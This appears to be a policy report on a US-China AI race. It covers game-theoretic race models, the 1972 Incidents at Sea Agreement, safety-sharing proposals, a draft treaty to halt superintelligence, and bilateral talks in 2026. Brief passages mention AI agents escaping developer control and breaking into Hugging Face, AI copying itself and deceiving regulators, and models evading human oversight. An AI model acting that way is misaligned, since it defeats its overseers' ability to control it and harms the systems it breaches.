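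The two governments may also disagree about L. If one thinks it is 100 and the other 250, the first will race whatever the second does, and the second will race because the first does, even though it would have kept an agreement. If the second thinks L is 400, it will restrain itself even if the first races, and the first gets 4 instead of −9. A government that is visibly very afraid can therefore encourage a less fearful rival to race. But if both think L is about 250, admitting their fear makes restraint possible. A government may not know which situation it is in, which is one reason to be careful about what it says.

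### What happens when rivals can see each other

The table treats racing as a yes-or-no choice. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each competitor decide how careful to be. In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ.
2. Each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
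3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works.

The e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. This parameter is the model's closest equivalent to a concern for relative gains.

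The authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose first that the teams don't know anybody's capability, including their own. Each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Giving up a small amount of safety raises that chance by the same amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds the same small amount of risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

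s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, both choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

If each of two teams knows its own capability but not its rival's, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x / (1 + e). At e = 1, a strong team with capability 1.5 picks 0.75, while a weak one with capability 0.2 picks only 0.1. The stronger team still wins, so the risk of disaster is highest when both are weak. Averaged over all possible pairs, the risk is 33 percent.

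When both teams' capabilities are public, the risk rises to 42 percent. A leader that is 0.25 ahead can keep a safety level of only 0.25, because at any higher level the follower could overtake it by dropping its own precautions. The chance of disaster is then 75 percent. More information raises the risk here because the two teams are more often close in capability than both weak.

This result can reverse. When enmity is lower and capability matters little compared with cutting corners, the public case can be safer than the private one.

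Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one assumption that matters a great deal. In the earlier model the highest score always wins, while in theirs luck plays a part. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then

chance that state 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is the usual mathematical constant and m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins about 60 percent of the time at m = 2 and 88 percent at m = 10.

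They find that more decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a small advantage gained by cutting corners is worth more. In their main example, public information is riskier than private information only when m, which measures decisiveness, is above about 6. In less decisive races, public information is safer because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to cut corners.

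Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build long-range missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information might have prevented the race. Information had the opposite effect with Sputnik. The Soviet Union showed openly that it was slightly ahead in space, and the Americans rushed to launch a satellite of their own.

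These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. The number of missiles clearly increased during the missile race, but it is less clear that anyone became more careless in building them.

They also find that if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, both states choose less safety, because each then gets less benefit from its own caution. AI looks more like this case than the one where only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster, since a follower releases its own models a few months after the leader.

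In both papers, the states choose once and can't react to each other afterwards. They can therefore use information to decide when to cut corners, but it can't help them keep a bargain. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could have a different role where agreements are possible, and later models confirm this.

### *The Manhattan Trap*

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended that the US race to human-level AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs behind such a race also imply that it is self-defeating.

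Katzke and Futerman ask what follows for someone who holds two of those beliefs, but they don't defend either one. The first is that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, would give the state that builds it first a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, understand this, and care above all about survival.

A race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) raises the risk of war. If American ASI could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, a rational Chinese government would see the project as a threat to its existence and might try to stop it by force before it was finished. The United States probably couldn't hide the project, because it would need huge data centres. China could keep up if its spies managed to steal the work, but would have more reason to attack if they couldn't. *Superintelligence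 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on this argument, adds that a race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

The next danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that an advantage can be decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, because otherwise other states would catch up or intervene. Fast improvement also leaves the least time to work out how to control the AI.

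Even an ASI that obeyed its owners would give those few people the same advantage over their fellow citizens that it gave their country over its rivals. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States.

So Katzke and Futerman conclude that an ASI race is a trust dilemma. They give mutual restraint a payoff of 10, racing alone 2, both racing 1 and restraining alone 0. If p is the chance that the rival restrains itself, then restraint pays when

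10p > 2p + (1 − p), which means p > 1/9.

Given these numbers, a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race. The authors therefore believe that checks on an agreement could be "far from perfect" and still work.

The weak point is the payoff of 2 for winning the race. The three dangers Katzke and Futerman describe are reasons to think that winning would be much worse than it sounds, but they don't show that it would be worse than sharing the world with an armed rival. A government that is confident about controlling its ASI might value winning at 12, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they can't really rule this out.

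In another example from the same paper, Katzke and Futerman accept that racing is the rational choice. Suppose the United States thinks that building ASI carries a 10 percent risk of a fatal loss of control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI, an outcome it considers just as bad. On these figures, the United States should restrain itself only if it is more than 90 percent sure that China will do the same, whereas their table required only 11 percent. The conclusion that a little trust is enough therefore depends on the payoffs they chose.

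Many advocates of racing would say that the chance of Chinese restraint is close to zero. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that disputes the case for racing, quotes one of them: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Someone who believes this could agree that the race is a trap and still see no way out of it.

The first belief may also be false. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner's advantage would be decisive, but still favour cooperation. Without a decisive advantage, states would have less to gain from winning, but also less reason to expect an attack. Katzke and Futerman's argument would then be much weaker, and restraint would need a different justification.

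The argument is also narrow in scope. Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, since military and civilian uses are almost indistinguishable, but they expect an ASI project to be easier to distinguish. However, the leading AI companies are training general-purpose models for paying customers, and it isn't obvious which training run would count as the start of an ASI project. The argument is quite persuasive against a secret crash programme, but it applies much less to the competition that already exists.

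### When one side is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, combines several of these ideas. Two states choose whether to race for ASI or pause. Racing makes a state faster but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. The model also includes the gap between the states, how much the loser suffers, and how uncertain the technology is.

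When the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, their formulas give the same three games as the table. Both states race when C is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if the other does. Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting is less tempting when it may not decide who wins.

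A fourth possibility appears when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both raced or both paused, and C is 2. The leader does best to pause whatever the follower does, since it will probably win anyway and has the most to lose from an accident. But the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses, which is worth the risk. The paper calls this "subversion".

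American officials who fear that China would exploit a pause have this situation in mind, and it supports their fear as long as losing the race is disastrous. If the loser suffers only half as much, the follower pauses too. Similarly, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of risky technology races, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

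A negotiator could therefore help by making it less frightening to come second, even before states agree to any limit on AI. Jervis similarly argued that states in general find it easier to cooperate when they can withstand being cheated for a while, because they don't have to act on the first ambiguous sign of a threat.

### States are not single players

The models so far treat the United States and China as one player each, but several companies are racing inside each country. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with e = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 60 percent when no team knows any team's capabilities, and from 42 to 67 percent when all capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. A government that holds all its companies to the same safety rules might get some of the same benefit without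 a merger.

Companies and their governments also face different payoffs. A company can lose at most everything it has, while a state may lose millions of people. L may therefore be 400 for the government but 100 for its companies. The government would then want restraint but would have to impose it on its companies.

Politicians have their own electoral interests. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidential elections come every four years, which favours short-term decisions. A president who accepts a limit could lose votes for it at the next election, while voters never see the accident it prevents. Jervis adds that leaders can't bind their successors. A rival therefore has to consider whether both this president and the next will keep the agreement.

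### What if leaders doubt the danger?

The choice in the table depends on how much risk racing adds. A president might believe that a disaster would mean a loss (L) of 250, but that racing alone raises its chance from 1 to 2 percent rather than to 6. Racing then gains 10 and adds an expected loss of only 2.5. For this president, L would have to be above 1,000 before restraint made sense, even if the rival restrained itself too. Changing such a leader's mind would take evidence that going faster makes a catastrophe more likely, not just evidence that AI could cause one.

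*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes how military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders interpret the same uncertainty about risk differently, even within one government. Actions that one state considers sensible hedging can look like aggression to its rival.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence includes a 2023 letter with over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity, and an executive order by President Biden that made developers share safety test results. This evidence is weaker than they suggest. Polls and letters reveal little about what Trump or Xi believes, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Almost all of the evidence is also from the West, but in a stag hunt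 both sides must cooperate.

### A race without a finish line

In the early models, the race ends when one side wins. But AI companies earn money during the race, and it may never have a winner. Suppose each state that races in the table also earns 5 from selling AI, whether or not its rival races. The turning points for L then rise from 200 and 333 to 300 and 500, which makes restraint harder to justify.

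They may also make it less risky, because falling behind for a few months does not mean losing for good. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this kind of race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no risk until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. After that, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks as its rival advances at a rate β.

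In the simplest version, the risk of disaster per unit of time jumps to a constant λ once the leading firm crosses the safety line. If two firms start side by side on that line, the possible outcomes depend on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. That is the growth in profit each would give up if both slowed down to the speed of safety research.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, endless racing is no longer stable. That is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone.
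- In between, both racing and a safe pace are stable, much as in the stag hunt.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half the maximum speed, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to 90% of the maximum, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Restraint then makes sense at a much lower level of risk, because firms give up less to stay safe. This is an argument for governments to share safety research even if they can't agree on limits.

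Fudenberg and Koh also show why secrecy can be harmful once rivals can respond to each other. Firms may keep to a safe pace because they know cheating would restart the race, but the longer a firm can hide its progress, the more tempting cheating becomes. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk is high, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each carrying on and hoping the other will quit first.

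Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their cooperative outcome, the firm that is ahead slows down and lets the other catch up, and then they advance together. But the US government wants to keep its lead. If it values the lead itself, and not just the profits that come with it, it may refuse to let China catch up, which cooperation in the model requires. However, the firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that players who also cared about the harm to society would find restraint easier.

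Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have also published two models. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model in Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* includes the returns states earn before the race ends and their beliefs about costs and timing. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) finds that conditions for cooperation can emerge once the risks accumulate over time. As in the table, the size of the shared danger makes cooperation possible.

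### Games with real players

There is less evidence about how people behave in such a race. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 study by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who had people play a simulation game about the development of radically transformative AI. Players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. That fits the argument about war, though players don't face the real consequences of their choices, and the game's rules influence how desperate a losing side feels.

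*GT-HarmBench* (2026) puts AI models in similar situations. In one, a defence minister asks whether to accept strict, verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their development. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up development, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits. We can't infer from a single example how a real minister would decide, but a minister who asks an AI model for advice might get a different answer depending on the supplier.

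### Restraint one activity at a time

A government can decide on each AI activity separately. Restraint makes sense for an activity if the gain from going ahead is smaller than the added risk times L, and both the gain and the risk vary widely between activities.

Suppose that letting software order a nuclear launch would give a state an advantage of only 1 over its rival, instead of 10, but would add the same risks as in the table. A state would then do better to refrain at any L above 20 if its rival refrained, and at any L above about 33 if its rival went ahead. So at L = 100, two governments that would rationally race to build better models would each refuse to let software order a launch, whatever the other did.

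## What a guideline between rivals can contain

A government that has found an activity where restraint serves its interests still has to decide what to promise its rival. The promise could cover research into better methods, the development of a model, its public release or its military use. The government also has to decide how binding the promise should be, from an unwritten understanding between two presidents to a treaty implemented through domestic laws. Finally, it has to consider whether its rival could detect a breach.

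These three properties vary independently. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bound the Soviet Union about as firmly as international law can, but the Soviet Union secretly went on making biological weapons for years. An unwritten promise not to publish the weights of a dangerous model would be much less binding, but anyone with an internet connection could notice if a company broke it.

### From a warning to a halt

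Most proposals for AI combine some of these six kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Example | What a state gives up | What it learns about its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Warn the other side when an AI agent escapes | Some secrecy, and the option of denying the accident | That something went wrong, and roughly what |
| Exchange of safety practice | Explain how to test a model for help with pathogens | Know-how, and perhaps some of its lead | How well the rival understands a danger |
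| Parallel national rules | Each country requires tests before release under its own law | Some of its companies' freedom | What the rival's law demands, but less about who obeys it |
| Joint red line | Neither side lets software order a nuclear launch | One option, often one it didn't want | What the rival will renounce in public |
| Cap | No training run above a stated number of FLOP | The top end of its programme | The scale of the rival's work, if the rival declares it or admits inspectors |
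| Halt | No further progress towards superintelligence | Everything it hoped to gain from better models | Whether the rival has stopped, if it can see the rival's chips and researchers |

A red line bans an activity entirely for both sides, while a cap allows it up to a certain size. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, and both continued testing.

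The table lists the rules roughly in order of how much a state gives up, but a state doesn't always learn more about its rival by giving up more. If it accepts a cap or a halt without declarations or inspectors, it gives up a lot and learns almost nothing. Even under a less demanding rule, such as one requiring warnings about accidents, a government may not know whether a silent rival has had no accidents or has hidden them.

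### A rule for warships

During the Cold War, American and Soviet ships and aircraft followed each other around the oceans. According to the Federation of American Scientists, ships bumped one another and both sides made threatening movements. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, during President Nixon's visit to Moscow.

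The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement requires captains to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring where traffic is heavy. A ship spying on another must keep a safe distance. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Each government also warns of dangerous exercises, normally three to five days ahead, and the two navies meet every year to review complaints.

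The agreement does not limit how many ships a navy may have or what weapons they carry, and it even allows the spying. The Soviet navy kept growing through the 1970s without breaking any of the agreement's rules.

Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the negotiators needed only two sessions of nine days each, because naval staffs treated the talks as a practical matter and kept them away from political attention. Other countries copied the idea, and the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such agreements with Moscow. In 1989 the two superpowers added a pact, recorded in the United Nations treaty register as *Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (1990), that also covers harmful interference with each other's command networks.

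Governments could want something close to that last rule for AI. They could agree to keep their AI agents out of each other's nuclear command systems, power grids and hospitals, and to warn each other before a test that might spread to the open internet. Specialists could meet every year to discuss incidents, as the admirals did. None of this would require either side to reveal how good its models are.

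Other features of the naval agreement don't carry over to AI. A captain can see the ship alongside and read its flag, so the victim of a breach knows about it at once. A network operator who finds an AI agent may not know whose it is, or whether anyone sent it. Naval officers also follow orders, whereas nobody at OpenAI ordered its agents to break into Hugging Face. A rule addressed to commanders does little to restrain an agent that has escaped its developer's control.

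Warships and AI models differ most in where the danger comes from. A destroyer in port can't ram anyone, so a rule about how captains behave at sea covers most of the risk of a collision. A model can cause harm if somebody steals it, publishes it or loses control of it during a test, so a rule that limits conduct but not capability covers much less of the risk.

Governments can also disagree about what a rule covers. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow regarded as its own and therefore outside the agreement. A government could similarly argue that an AI rule applies to its armed forces but not to a private company's agents.

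According to FAS, the United States and China signed an agreement in January 1998 to consult on military safety at sea. It set up meetings but gave pilots and captains no detailed rules. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for 11 days. Three years of consultation had not prevented the collision, though detailed rules might not have prevented it either.

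### Sharing safety without a bargain

The most modest of the main proposals for AI is what Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls "AI safety in parallel", which requires no joint rules. Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does. The two would warn each other of new threats and share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading a human operator. Sheehan, who works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the United States has more to teach about technical research. China has four years' experience of making companies register and test their models.

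Sheehan doesn't expect either side to trust the other's promises. He thinks officials who discuss a risk in detail can tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about it. He would also keep chips out of the talks. If China offered to do more about safety in return for looser export controls, he would reject the offer, because he doesn't think a government can do safety work well if it does it only as a grudging concession.

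Dylan Welch makes a similar case in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. He expected little from the September 2026 summit, since the two countries have different priorities, politics and business models, but wanted them to build channels before needing them.

This approach works best if each government already has enough reason to be careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, understanding the other side's tests better doesn't stop either government from racing. It helps only if it convinces a leader that the danger is greater than he thought, or that the rival is less reckless than he feared. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach "might well prove insufficient". Judging a country by its delegation can also be misleading, because the experts a government sends abroad may be much more careful than the engineers who build its models.

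Sharing safety techniques could also do harm by making a rival's models more capable. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. That seems sensible, but nobody can reliably measure those percentages in advance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, made models both safer and more useful. Guest and Williams (2024) add in *Topics for track IIs* that research into how models work internally seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts.

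Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine this problem topic by topic. They ask whether working together would advance AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They rate the risks as follows:

| Topic | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
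|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols suit such a guideline best because they mostly record what both sides already know. The two countries could agree, for example, on what counts as an AI incident and when a company must report one. Verification research develops ways to check claims about things like how much compute a training run used. It usually doesn't improve models, but engineers who design a checking device together may learn about each other's hardware, and one side could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues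 suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers that run safety experiments can also train dangerous models. Evaluations test what a model can do. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers have to get the best performance out of it, and their methods may be useful to anyone who wants a better model. For example, the harmless-looking instruction to "think step by step" improved models' results on many tasks. Tests for weapons-related abilities also require knowledge about weapons.

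The tests that Sheehan most wants to share are among the harder ones to share safely. To get around this, Guest and Williams suggest that experts discuss how to organise testing in general, but share technical detail only about tests of whether a model could evade human oversight. That would leave out much of what a country needs to know about biological weapons.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they didn't estimate the benefits of cooperation. Protocols may be safe to share partly because they contain little that a rival doesn't already know. The ideal technology to share would be something like the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for it in the early 1960s. The lock made a bomb safer without making it more powerful, and few AI safety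 techniques separate safety from capability so clearly.

### What to put on the agenda

Topics for discussion need to interest both sides as well as be safe to discuss. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for shared concerns in 44 documents from US and Chinese governments and companies, which they read in the original languages. They graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak, and found it was at least moderate in every major category of risk except privacy. Promising topics included making AI systems more transparent and reliable, and using AI to improve safety.

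Many of these topics are far from catastrophic risk. Two governments can agree that users should know more about a chatbot without agreeing on what to do about a model that could design a virus. The researchers also collected the documents in April 2024, and Trump later revoked one of the most important American ones, Biden's executive order. The overlap shows where a conversation could begin, but it is much weaker evidence of what either government would accept as a rule.

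Chinese and Western scientists have gone further in Track II dialogues, which are talks between people who don't represent their governments. They agreed on red lines that included AI systems copying themselves without permission and deceiving regulators. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) also quotes their call for leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The scientists can't make companies or governments comply, but they have found wording that experts from both countries could sign.

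The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is addressed to people who do have that power. The Washington think tank published five steps for the two governments ahead of their September talks:

- Set up a line for urgent AI warnings (they agreed to an incident channel later that month).
- Define a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing AI development.
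- Create a working group on testing, restrictions and the pace of development.
- Declare that research on keeping AI aligned with human intentions and under control should be public, and publish it.
- Have the two presidents issue a joint statement on the danger of losing control.

The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which wanted to separate such threats from "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress reasonably sees this as an opening. But the two governments would have to say which side of that line chip controls fall on, so defining the phrase could reopen the whole dispute over chips. The think tank also notes that people in China use "loss of control" to mean several different things.

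CCTV also said that the United States must first show that any rules apply to its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington could largely satisfy this condition, because American states are already investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require outside audits of frontier models from January 2028. A secret federal licensing system that exempts Chinese open models makes it harder for Washington to make that case.

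The think tank argues that publishing better ways of controlling AI would not give up a lasting competitive advantage. Human feedback is a counterexample, since it helped turn text predictors into products that people would pay for. The argument that the United States could gain by publishing even if China didn't is more convincing. If Moonshot or DeepSeek built an American control method into an open model, users everywhere might get a safer model, at least until somebody trained the safeguards out. Whether publishing is worth it depends on how much the method also makes the model more capable.

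### Slowing down

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories used "automated" development to mean using AI to build better AI, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control.

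The letter asks only for the means to slow down if necessary, not for a slowdown itself. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signatories didn't define how pacing would work, as the Center for American Progress points out. People could therefore sign without agreeing on who should slow down, by how much, or who would decide. Those details matter between rivals because they affect who leads. If every developer has to advance at the same reduced speed, the United States keeps its lead, and China may suspect that this is the purpose. If only the most advanced developers slow down, China can catch up, and the United States has to accept losing its lead.

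Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected the idea of a pause on 8 September, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His objection applies only to pausing alone. Either government could still support building the tools for a joint slowdown without slowing anything yet.

### A draft agreement to stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most ambitious proposal, a complete draft agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence until developers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leading figures expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction.

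The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council governing the agreement, and the council could act only if both agreed. Other countries could join as parties. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out, and could use sanctions or stronger measures against anyone who tried to build superintelligence.

The draft sets these limits on the compute used in training:

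- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft prohibits training, apart from exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.
- For further training of models that already exist, the limit is 10²³ FLOP.

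The hypothetical frontier training run from the start of this report, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be 120 times the main limit. DeepSeek's R1, which the researchers say took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to move the hardware to a declared site within 120 days. At the speed assumed earlier, a hidden cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone trying to break the limit would therefore have to hide or link many such clusters.

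A limit on compute alone wouldn't limit capability for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After n years, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what takes 3ⁿ times as much compute today. It would match the invented frontier run, which is about 120 times the limit, in less than four and a half years, since 3^4.4 is about 120. A single new method can also bring a sudden gain. By another estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

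The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Officials would ban some of this research and allow the rest under supervision. Research on narrow uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

Scher and colleagues say that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability, so governments should stop well before they reach one. They consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. A government that puts the danger much lower would give up valuable medicines, software and military power to prevent something it doesn't expect.

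The draft would also reward successful cheating. A state that secretly trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP while everyone else stayed below 10²⁴ would probably gain a bigger lead than it could by racing openly. The research limits are especially vulnerable to cheating, because new ideas can come from experiments too small for satellites to detect.

It isn't obvious which country the draft would favour. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead as one of its drawbacks. A Chinese negotiator might complain instead that American companies would keep their better models and larger stock of chips, while China would lose the chance to catch up by training new models. Each side would be comparing the deal with what it expected to happen without one.

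The head of the agreement's technical body could tighten the limits in an emergency, but keeping them tighter for more than thirty days would require both governments' approval. If methods kept improving despite the research ban, either government could block the lower limit needed to keep up with those improvements.

Part of the draft may already be out of date. It concentrates on training because, in August 2025, running existing models didn't seem to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do a substantial share of AI research, governments would have to control their use as well, which would be more intrusive and harder to check. By September 2026, the Center for American Progress was reporting that a leading AI company said this automation of research had begun.

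The researchers acknowledge that neither government currently wants such an agreement. They propose reaching it in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. Those first steps would closely resemble Sheehan's, but the researchers' main goal is a binding agreement, which he considers a bonus.

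## What the United States and China have agreed since 2023

Governments have so far tried only the mildest of these rules. Since 2023 the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, warn each other of incidents, and keep people in charge of some military decisions. Some of these commitments appear in texts that both governments published. The rest are known from officials' accounts of conversations, and the two sides' accounts don't always match.

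### Geneva and the two-year gap

Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to set up a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. The two governments met once under it, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules. The Americans called it "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

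The White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the stall in Geneva partly on who attended, and want both countries to send senior officials and technical experts. They would limit the talks to a modest exchange of technical practice and exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models.

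In November 2024 Biden and Xi declared that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with that statement, but says the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

### Beijing and New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in answer to a question at a press briefing that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives no date, agenda or delegation for the talks. Treasury Secretary Bessent counted upcoming talks on "AI protocols", which could mean anything from a phone list to a treaty annex, among the visit's three most important achievements, aisafetychina reports.

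By July officials expected to hold talks in September, before Xi's trip to Washington, according to Reuters' sources cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The talks would be the first on AI under the Trump administration. In New York the weekend before the summit, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Bessent mentioned two such risks, uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's Arabic report *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026).

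Bessent and He also negotiate tariffs. That probably helps, because both men can get a decision from their presidents. But it also brings AI safety closer to the bargaining over trade and chips, which Sheehan wants to avoid, as do MacCarthy and Schonander.

### Two texts from Washington

Before Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added "That is China's position also." Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes both this and Xi's remark at the White House that the development of AI should be "always under human control".

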